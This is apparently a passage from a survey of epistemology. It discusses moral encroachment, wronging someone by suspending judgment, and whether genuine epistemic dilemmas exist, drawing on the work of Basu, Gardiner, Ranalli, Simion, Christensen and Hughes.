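According to moral encroachment, moral considerations can affect whether a belief is epistemically justified. Basu and Schroeder argue for this view with the example of a spouse who apologizes for believing you were drinking, although her belief had no epistemic fault except that it was false. This is a poor apology, like saying sorry for taking back a book you had lent someone and had every right to reclaim. They infer that a belief that wrongs someone must also fall short epistemically. But if the threshold for justification were high enough everywhere to exclude the spouse's belief, it would also exclude many ordinary beliefs about the weather and the news. So they hold that the threshold rises only where more is morally at stake.

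The threshold rule can represent this. If a true belief has a value of 1 and the moral harm of mistaking Franklin for an attendant lowers the value of a false belief to −99, the threshold is 99/(1 + 99) = 0.99. At a probability of 0.95, believing has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, while suspending has a value of 0. The epistemic standard itself then requires the woman to suspend judgment, so she faces no conflict. At the same probability, she may still believe that it will rain, because a mistake about the weather does less harm.

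Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, objects that on this view a person could gain evidence for a belief and thereby lose her justification for it. Suppose a man seems to be selling drugs for a local gang, and his clothing and behavior make it 92 percent likely that he is a member. You then learn that all the gang's members are Asian, as he is, and that few other people in the area are. This might raise the probability to 96 percent. But your belief now rests partly on his race, so encroachment might raise the threshold for justification to 99 percent.

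A defender of encroachment can accept this result, since you have learned something about both the man and what is at stake. Another of Gardiner's examples is harder to accept. A teacher believes of half his students that they will do better than average, but withholds belief about the rest, although he has equally good evidence that they will do worse. This may be kind, but it doesn't seem epistemically ideal.

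Enoch and Spectre raise what is probably the most serious problem. A higher threshold for belief doesn't change how confident the woman is. If she merely thinks that Franklin is *probably* an attendant, he has much the same complaint against her. If your spouse's confidence that you are drinking again jumps from 10 percent to 80, you will hardly feel better when you learn that she stopped short of belief. Yet it is hard to argue that moral considerations should keep people from adjusting their confidence to the evidence.

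*Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) replies that forming a belief ends inquiry, while updating a credence doesn't. A woman who is only 95 percent confident may still look to see whether Franklin is in uniform. That difference explains why believing would be worse, but it doesn't show that her confidence would be harmless.

Evidence can also be strong enough to meet the raised threshold. If the statistics made it 99.5 percent likely that Franklin was an attendant, encroachment would no longer forbid the belief, but he would have just as much reason to resent it. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, accordingly treats encroachment and doxastic wronging as separate doctrines, and prefers to combine them. But if a belief can wrong someone even when the evidence meets the raised threshold, the conflict that encroachment was supposed to remove returns.

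In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) let practical factors shift a kind of threshold in a slightly different way. If both 90 and 99 percent were reasonable thresholds, suspending judgment would be epistemically permitted and morally required for the woman. She could then meet every requirement, and moral considerations would not change what her evidence justifies.

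### A moral standard against an epistemic one

An evidentialist can say that the woman's belief was epistemically right and morally wrong. Gendler takes this kind of view about a society structured by race, where it seems "impossible to be both rational and equitable". People lose information if they ignore racial statistics, but if they absorb them, they acquire associations that they may reject and have to work to suppress.

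Gendler reports experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which many people ignored such statistics. Participants were willing to let insurers charge more in riskier neighborhoods until they learned that the risk correlated with the neighborhoods' racial composition. Most then rejected the same figures. Their refusal may have been morally admirable, but the figures were still just as informative.

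On this view, the woman is in the same position as Sally, the wife with evidence of an affair, except that the requirement is moral rather than prudential. Neither case involves a conflict between two epistemic requirements. Basu and Schroeder point out that even the clash with morality disappears if Mark Nelson is right that there are no positive epistemic duties, because people can then avoid wrongful beliefs without failing epistemically.

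Enoch and Spectre still see problems with accepting such a clash. The rules of baseball may require an umpire to call a child safe when kindness suggests calling him out, but those rules have authority only within the game. Morality and epistemology both seem to tell people what they ought to do or believe, taking everything relevant into account. Enoch and Spectre also doubt that anyone could knowingly follow the moral requirement, since it sounds close to incoherent to say, "The evidence clearly shows that my friend behaved shamefully, but on moral grounds I refuse to believe it."

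The second objection is much weaker when morality requires only suspension of judgment. Someone at a party can sensibly think, "He's very likely an attendant, but I'm not going to assume so." An evidentialist can answer the first objection by denying that epistemic requirements alone settle what someone should believe. Someone can grant that a belief fits her evidence and still ask whether she has good moral reason not to form it.

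### Whether the statistics justified the belief

Gardiner thinks the woman's belief was already unjustified by ordinary epistemic standards. If 95 percent of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has just died, you may believe that a yellow bird *probably* died, but not that a yellow bird died. This restriction is close to Smith's view of lottery tickets, and it doesn't depend on morality. If the same is true of the club's statistics, epistemic standards didn't require the woman to hold her belief, so they don't conflict with what she owes Franklin.

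She supports this by changing the example. Suppose that the club has a more even mix of members and staff, and that someone who hasn't checked carefully whom he is pointing at tells the woman that Franklin is an attendant. She could then be more likely to be wrong than in the original case, yet her mistake seems less offensive. If the original belief were objectionable only because 95 percent is too low when a mistake would be so serious, a belief with a less reliable basis should be more objectionable.

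The woman also had better evidence than the statistics. Franklin wasn't in uniform, he was about eighty, and he was behaving like a host. Even if one attendant in a hundred worked out of uniform, while members never wore one, his clothes would have lowered the probability that he was an attendant from 95 percent to about 16 percent. By the cautious juror's thresholds, she should have suspended judgment. So the real incident gives little support to the idea that respecting the evidence can require a racist belief. To support that idea, we need the artificial case in which the statistics are all she has.

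Gardiner's proposal is open to dispute in the artificial case, since philosophers such as Dorst think that good enough odds can justify belief. The proposal also doesn't cover the spouse, whose evidence is the smell of wine on your sleeve, or a woman who believes only that Franklin is probably an attendant.

Gardiner also argues that the moral character of a belief about what is probable depends on the wider understanding it belongs to. A consultant who thinks that a woman in an office corridor is probably an administrative assistant may assume that women ought to have subordinate jobs, or he may regard their absence from management as an injustice. Only the first outlook is sexist, and it is also false and badly supported. This explains much about prejudice but does not fully account for Franklin's complaint, because he could reasonably object to the woman's inference about him even if she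 deplored the history that had made it reliable.

### Wronging someone by suspending judgment

Suspending judgment about people can hurt them too. In *Suspensive Wronging*, Ranalli (2025) changes the example of the suspicious spouse so that she no longer believes the worst. Carver, a recovering alcoholic, has been sober for a year. At a dinner party he drinks nothing, but another guest spills a vodka martini on his shirt. In the commotion he texts his wife, Margaret, that it was wine. When he comes home smelling of vodka, she suspends judgment about whether he has been drinking. Ranalli thinks Carver could fairly feel hurt and expect an apology, just as he could if she believed he had been drinking.

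In a second example, Sam, a senior FBI agent, suspends judgment about whether his colleague Scully is a poor candidate for promotion because she is a woman. He treats her exactly as he treats the men, and she has no idea that he is undecided. Ranalli holds that Sam still wrongs her, because he ought to believe that she is as capable as the men.

Ranalli argues that this holds on each of the main accounts of suspension. If suspension is an attitude that keeps a question open, Margaret is still asking whether her husband was honest with her. If it is a middling credence, she would bet no more on his honesty than on his dishonesty. Raleigh's account is the hardest to fit, since Margaret could believe that her evidence doesn't settle the matter and trust Carver anyway. But Raleigh also requires her to lack belief either way, and Ranalli says the insult lies in this failure to trust. If that is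 right, dropping the question wouldn't help, because Carver wants her to believe him.

Calling Sam "neutral" can make his attitude sound innocent. Ranalli therefore distinguishes being neutral about the answer to a question from being morally neutral, meaning neither right nor wrong. Desmond Tutu said that people who are neutral in situations of injustice have chosen the oppressor's side. Ranalli doesn't think this is literally true of Sam, who hasn't accepted his sexist co-director's opinion. But a person can still be at fault for not taking the right side.

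Morality and evidence favor the same belief in Sam's case, because he has excellent evidence that Scully's sex doesn't make her worse at her job. Both also favor belief when people refuse to take a view on a victim's well-supported testimony. Gardiner argues in *Banal Skepticism and the Errors of Doubt* that people who doubt rape accusations often set the standard for belief too high and underestimate how farfetched the remaining possibilities of error are. If so, their suspension of judgment is an epistemic mistake as well as a possible wrong to the victim. A friend can believe her without thinking that a court could convict on the same evidence.

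Margaret's case depends on how good her evidence is. If Carver's record and his message make it 95 percent likely that he stayed sober, she should believe him by the cautious juror's standard, and she fails him on both counts by staying neutral. But the smell of vodka doesn't fit his story about wine. If it lowers the probability to 60 percent, that standard requires her to suspend judgment, and by Ranalli's reasoning she may wrong him by doing so. Basu and Schroeder disagree with each other about whether anyone can wrong a person by *not* believing something.

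Encroachment could remove this clash only by lowering the threshold for belief. Suppose that a true belief that Carver stayed sober has a value of 2 and a false one has a value of −1. The threshold is then 1/3, so Margaret ought to believe that he stayed sober even if her evidence makes it 60 percent likely that he didn't. This example shows why, as Enoch and Spectre note, it is highly controversial whether how bad it is to miss a true belief can lower the standard.

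They also question what Carver would gain from Margaret's belief. If she told him that the evidence showed he had been drinking, but that she believed otherwise for the sake of their marriage, he would probably want an apology for what she said about the evidence. Perhaps she owes him a fair hearing and some patience rather than belief, in which case she can give him both and still follow her evidence.

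In Ranalli's other example, a couple want to buy a house, and there is probably a suitable school nearby for their child, who has special needs. He thinks they would wrong the child by not keeping the question open, even if it is epistemically rational for them to believe that the school exists. But like Ruth with her front door, they can believe that the school exists and still check.

If Margaret owes Carver belief when her evidence is too weak for it, the conflict is still between morality and evidence. It would be a conflict within epistemology only if trusting one's spouse were itself an epistemic requirement, as following the evidence is. Sarah Stroud argues that friendship demands bias in favor of one's friends. According to Gardiner, Stroud considers revising epistemic norms to allow this bias but finds the idea unattractive. So even Stroud describes this demand as one to be epistemically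 irrational, not as a second epistemic duty.

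## Whether the conflicts are true dilemmas

If friendship demands that someone ignore her evidence, she may have to fail either her friend or her standards of belief, but she isn't in an epistemic dilemma. For two conflicting requirements to form one, four conditions must hold:

1. Both requirements apply to her.
2. Both are epistemic.
3. She can't meet them both.
4. Neither takes precedence over the other.

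Many of these cases seem to fail one of the first three conditions. If McGrath is right, the patient's evidence doesn't require her to believe that her spots are benign while she ought to wait. Sally's reason not to believe in her husband's affair is prudential. Ruth can meet both her requirements if people may check what they already believe. The fourth condition is harder to apply, and philosophers disagree about whether a dilemma requires it.

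### How one norm takes precedence

Simion (2024), in *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, draws on work about moral dilemmas to explain why a clash of norms isn't enough. One norm can take precedence over another in three ways:

- **Overriding.** You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, but on the way you see a child drowning. Saving the child matters more than keeping the promise.
- **Undercutting.** Someone's testimony that the train leaves at 8 gives you a reason to be at the station by then. If you learn that your informant is a compulsive liar, the reason loses its force.
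- **Derivation.** George promises to phone Anna at exactly twelve. When his watch shows 11:45 he takes a nap, not caring that he will be late. But the watch is an hour fast, and he ends up calling at exactly twelve. He has kept his promise without doing what a promise-keeper would do, since a promise-keeper with that watch would have called at eleven. The norm of acting like a promise-keeper derives from the norm of keeping promises, so the second has priority, which is why we think George was lucky.

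Sophie's choice between her children is a true dilemma because her obligations to them are equally weighty, neither undercuts the other, and neither derives from the other.

Simion thinks that in alleged epistemic dilemmas, one norm usually takes precedence over the other. In one example, a mathematician proves a surprising theorem, and several distinguished colleagues tell her, wrongly, that the proof contains a subtle fallacy. If their testimony defeats her support for the theorem, she should adopt whichever attitude fits the support she has left. Some philosophers, such as Lasonen-Aarnio and Timothy Williamson, deny that the testimony defeats her knowledge, and hold that she should stand by the theorem, though she may deserve blame for a disposition to ignore evidence. On either view, one norm has priority. Simion concludes that epistemic norms often conflict, but that dilemmas are much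 harder to find.

On this view, a person in an ordinary conflict always has a right response and needs no excuse for giving it. She can also work out what to do from the norms, at least if she can see which has priority. Whether she deserves blame is a separate question, since George deserves some blame even though he kept his promise. The main objection is that there might still be something wrong with a response that violates a norm, even when that norm gives way to another.

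### The best response may still be flawed

Christensen (2021) presses this objection in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*. He counts a case as a dilemma if a person must violate some requirement of rationality whatever she believes, even if one response is better than the rest. He takes from the moral philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse the idea that the best response to a dilemma can leave a "residue". In *Epistemic Dilemmas*, Hughes describes the difference between Christensen and Simion as one about the word "dilemma". They do use the word differently, but they also seem to disagree about whether the best response violates any requirement.

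Besides a version of the hypoxia case, Christensen describes a detective, Bao, who correctly infers from excellent forensic evidence that Jocko is the criminal. Bao had taken a drug that badly distorts this kind of reasoning 99 percent of the time, and now learns this. The drug happened not to work this time. Christensen thinks that Bao should lose confidence in Jocko's guilt. But Jocko's guilt is still by far the best explanation of the total evidence, including the news about the drug, and a second detective with the same evidence would easily see this. So Bao's best response fails to respect the evidence.

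Christensen doesn't blame Bao. People with schizophrenic delusions aren't to blame for their irrational beliefs, so we can find fault with a belief without blaming the person who holds it. Christensen also doubts that epistemic principles have to give guidance, but his view gives some anyway, because one response is best.

Declan Smithies objects that dilemmas would undermine the value of rationality. He argues that if being rational means satisfying all its requirements, and nobody could satisfy them all, there can be no value in doing so. Christensen replies that rationality comes in degrees, like a car's efficiency. An efficient car is better than an inefficient one even if perfect efficiency is impossible.

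The reply is a good one, but it is less clear that Bao violates a requirement. The second detective shows that the evidence still points to Jocko. But the news about the drug casts doubt only on Bao's reasoning, so perhaps the same evidence requires the second detective to believe and Bao to suspend judgment. Even if Bao falls short of something by giving up a well-supported conclusion, it could be an ideal of the kind Knoks describes, which a person can fail to meet without breaking a strict rule.

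### Leaving the answer indeterminate

Nick Leonard agrees that the principles conflict in such cases, but he avoids the conclusion that a person must do what rationality forbids. As Christensen explains the proposal, a "resolution" is Leonard's term for a set of principles that a person can satisfy together, but could not if any other correct principle were added. In a simplified version of Bao's case, one resolution includes the principle of respecting evidence about one's own reliability, and another includes the principle of believing the best explanation. Bao ought to satisfy the correct resolution, but it is indeterminate which one that is.

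On this view, if Bao keeps the belief or suspends judgment, the response is neither determinately permissible nor determinately impermissible, which is different from letting Bao choose. Suddenly becoming convinced that Jocko is innocent would be determinately wrong, because it would satisfy neither resolution.

Leonard's view seems to leave blame without a firm basis, since it would be indeterminate whether Bao had done something that needs an excuse. For the same reason, Bao couldn't claim to have done nothing that needs one. The view gives some guidance by ruling out the worst responses, but it doesn't settle whether to keep the belief or suspend judgment.

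The main weakness of Leonard's view is that it seems unable to rank one response above the other. Christensen thinks it is plainly more rational for Bao to lose confidence, and that ignoring a warning becomes more irrational as the warning gets stronger. It is hard to see how Leonard can agree, since on Leonard's view a stronger warning still leaves two resolutions and no fact about which is correct. Leonard objects that anyone who ranks the responses has to explain how to weigh respect for logic against respect for higher-order evidence. Christensen admits to having no formula. But scientists have no formula for weighing a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data either, and some theories are still clearly better than others.

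Christensen also finds that the verdicts can depend on how we count principles. Suppose we state the laws of probability as three axioms, as philosophers often do, and trusting an expert would violate only one of them. If we count the axioms as three principles, a resolution that includes trusting the expert can still include the other two. If we count the laws as one principle, that resolution has to leave out all three axioms. The same person's degree of confidence could then be determinately irrational on the first count and indeterminate on the second.

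### Required to believe and required not to

Hughes defends a stronger view than Christensen's, on which neither requirement takes priority. In an example from Hughes (2017), in *Dilemmic Epistemology*, you look in the dishwasher for your favorite mug and see it exactly where you left it last night. You believe that it is there. But a thief has stolen it and left a perfect replica. Hughes accepts two norms:

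- **Truth:** One ought to believe only what is true.
- **Rationality:** One ought to be rational in what one believes.

The first norm forbids you to believe that your mug is in the dishwasher, while the second requires you to believe it. If you suspend judgment, you satisfy the first and violate the second.

This sounds contradictory, but Hughes shows that a contradiction follows only with further assumptions. Let B stand for your believing that the mug is there and O for "you ought to make it the case that". Hughes accepts both O(B) and O(not B). The negation of O(B) is "it is not the case that you ought to believe", which is a different claim from O(not B). Two principles would generate the contradiction:

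1. If you ought to do something, you may do it.
2. You may do something if and only if it is not the case that you ought not to do it.

If O(B) is true, the first principle implies that you may believe, and the second then implies that O(not B) is false. Hughes rejects the first principle because, together with the second, it rules out dilemmas. So in his view, what is epistemically required isn't always permitted.

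Hughes also denies that separate duties always combine into one. If you promise Jack to meet him and not Jill, and promise Jill to meet her and not Jack, you may have a duty to keep each promise. But it makes little sense to say that you have a single duty to keep both, because keeping both is logically impossible. So Hughes can accept that "ought" implies "can" for each requirement separately, since you can believe that the mug is there and you can also not believe it.

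Critics may reply that it must also be possible to fulfill all of one's duties together. A medic with one dose of an antidote and a hundred dying patients seems to have no duty to cure all of them, though she would if she had a hundred doses. Hughes answers that this seems obvious only because there are so many patients, and that with two it looks like an ordinary moral dilemma. But even with two patients, it is natural to say that the medic ought to save one and has done nothing wrong if she does.

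### Blame and guidance in Hughes's cases

Hughes separates doing wrong from deserving blame. If you believe that the mug is there, you violate the truth norm but have an excellent excuse, because everything suggested that the belief was true. If you suspend judgment, you comply with that norm but deserve blame for irrational caution.

Daniel Greco argues that there are no epistemic dilemmas because epistemic blame can always be avoided. *Epistemic Dilemmas Defended* (Hughes 2021) reports that Greco understands such blame as ceasing to trust someone as a source of information. If you know that you will stop trusting Dylan tomorrow whatever she concludes about vitamin C, then relying on her today means holding a belief that you know you will soon consider unsupported. Hughes replies that you can stop trusting her today. You wouldn't wait to stop trusting her if you knew that she was about to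 watch a broadcast of conspiracy theories and believe it.

Hughes also describes a case that meets Greco's test. Jamie is so vain that he often sees women's neutral expressions as flirtatious. If he believes what he seems to see, he is an unreliable judge of who likes him. If he disregards it with no reason to suspect a problem, he shows a disposition to ignore his senses, which also makes him unreliable. But Hughes concedes that we have no reason to stop trusting someone just because a perfect replica fooled her, so the mug case doesn't meet the test.

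Hughes's view can't help you choose what to believe about the mug, because you can't know that you are in a dilemma. But any view that includes the truth norm has the same problem, since people can't always tell what is true. A norm can also be useful even if it doesn't help in every case. A nurse can usually follow a rule to give morphine to patients in severe pain, even though some patients in severe pain show no sign of it. Hughes's *Epistemology Without Guidance* makes the stronger claim that considerations of guidance should play no part in choosing an epistemic theory.

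The most serious objection is that the two norms may not belong to the same standard. Christensen sets aside cases like the mug because a false belief based on excellent evidence doesn't reflect badly on the believer. If someone secretly replaces a patient's medicine with poison, the nurse who administers it hasn't failed in the way people do in a moral dilemma. Evidentialists can say the same about your belief, which fits your evidence even though it is false.

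Hughes answers that if there were nothing wrong with believing what one doesn't know, it would be hard to explain why a rational belief must come from a disposition that normally leads to knowledge, as his account requires. One answer, which Simion gave with Christoph Kelp and Harmen Ghijsen, is that knowledge makes a belief good without our having a duty to believe only what we know. A good summer's day is sunny, but nobody has a duty to make it sunny. Hughes replies that people do have such duties when meeting the standard is in their power. A good hospital is clean, for example, and its staff ought to keep it clean. But avoiding the false belief about the mug is hardly comparable to cleaning a hospital, because you could do it only by suspending judgment when nothing suggests that you should.

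George's promise creates a further problem for Hughes, who derives the rationality norm from a norm of believing only what one knows. By Simion's third test, the knowledge norm should then take priority, so there is no dilemma. Hughes replies that the two failures are too different to weigh against each other, because one concerns the result and the other the thinker's dispositions. Hughes may be right, and giving the knowledge norm priority would mean that you ought to suspend judgment about a mug you seem to see clearly. But if the failures differ that much in kind, there is less reason to treat them as violations of a single standard.

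### Suspension as a fallback

Sophie can't avoid her dilemma by refusing to choose, but Simion thinks our epistemic lives are easier because we can often suspend judgment. For example, if two equally trustworthy people disagree about when a train leaves, you should suspend judgment.

But an option can be available without being permitted. Simion herself thinks that people who suspend judgment despite strong evidence fail to meet an obligation. So the fallback claim has to be that if a person may neither believe nor disbelieve, she may suspend judgment. As Alexander objected, this comes close to assuming that there are no impasses. The claim needs an argument, such as Conee's argument that withholding requires no positive support.

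Even if the conditional claim is true, it doesn't rule out dilemmas in which requirements conflict. Suppose that one norm required you to believe that the train leaves at 8 and another required you to disbelieve it, with both keeping their full force. By suspending you would violate both, much as Sophie would fail both children by refusing to choose. Suspending is fine in the actual case because the two pieces of testimony cancel out, so neither belief nor disbelief is required. The canceling, not the availability of a third option, removes the conflict. And if Christensen is right about Bao, the clash is between believing and suspending, so suspending can't be a way around it.

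Simion offers two candidates for a true dilemma that she considers better than the usual ones, though they don't fully convince her. In both, Mary says that the train leaves at 8, and John, who is equally reliable, says that it doesn't. Anna then tells you that your evidence isn't balanced. She is as reliable as the others in one version and the most reliable person you know in the other. Simion suggests that you should perhaps suspend judgment about both the train and what your evidence supports. This seems right, because Anna doesn't say which way the evidence leans, so she gives you no reason to prefer Mary's answer to John's. If Anna says instead that you may not suspend judgment, the case is a small version of Turri's puzzle.

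Wagner distinguishes two claims that defenders of suspension may be making. The first is that suspending, though imperfect, is the best a person can rationally do. The second is that some form of neutrality is always permitted. Wagner attributes the first to Conee's 1994 paper. But if that paper's argument worked, it would support the stronger claim that withholding is justified.

The first claim is compatible with dilemmas, because the least bad response can still violate a requirement. Christensen thinks Bao's losing confidence is such a response, and Wagner thinks the same of Sarah's suspending judgment on all ten test answers. To show that Bao and Sarah aren't in dilemmas, one has to defend the second claim in a form that covers their cases, or show that one of the conflicting requirements doesn't apply.

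### Taking no attitude at all

Prohibitions on belief, disbelief and suspension don't create a true dilemma by themselves if a person is allowed to have no attitude toward the question, because she can then comply with all three. That is why Hughes, in presenting Turri's puzzle, adds that the mathematicians also advise against having no attitude.

Having no attitude doesn't satisfy a norm that requires belief. Clayton Littlejohn suggested to Hughes that rationality never requires belief and only forbids irrational attitudes, so you could satisfy both norms about the mug by taking no attitude toward whether it is there. Hughes replies that taking no attitude would make no sense for someone who wants to use the mug and is looking straight at what appears to be that mug.

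Wanting an answer to a question doesn't obviously create an epistemic duty to have one. Wagner thinks that a strong motivation to answer a question explains why someone feels trapped and doesn't simply drop it. That explains the person's state of mind, but not why dropping the question would violate a norm. *Epistemic Dilemmas, Epistemic Quasi-Dilemmas, and Quasi-Epistemic Dilemmas* spells out what is missing by holding that a genuine epistemic dilemma requires both a duty to believe something and a duty not to believe it.

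If Mark Nelson is right that there are no positive epistemic duties, no one is ever in that position. But it also follows that no one is ever epistemically required to believe anything, however strong the evidence. Someone who found the evidence for climate change uncomfortable could comply with every epistemic norm by putting the question out of her mind. Haziza's conditional norm has a similar result, though it still requires her to believe that the climate is changing if she takes any attitude toward the question. People who find this too lenient must accept some duties to believe, and those duties could in principle conflict with a requirement to suspend judgment.

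### Ending the struggle

The relief that suspending judgment often brings is poor evidence that it has solved a dilemma. Carl, the hospital worker who will never learn his test result, ends his struggle by suspending judgment, but he has only stopped considering the question, not answered it.

But his evidence called for neutrality from the start, so the norms didn't begin to agree when he stopped struggling. He could also have found relief by being distracted from the question for a while, or by talking himself into believing that he only had a cold, though that belief would have gone against his evidence.

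Sarah can end her struggle over the test in the same way, but in Wagner's terms she is then still in a dilemma, though no longer caught in it.

The absence of a struggle is equally poor evidence against a dilemma. Some philosophers argue that epistemic dilemmas can't be real, because people in them feel nothing like Sophie's anguish. Hughes replies that people often violate epistemic norms without being upset about it. Someone may hold badly supported beliefs about ancient Egypt, for example, and have no reason to be distressed by them.

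Wagner adds that if the norms forbade suspension, an ideal agent could not do what Sarah does and suspend judgment just to make the struggle stop.
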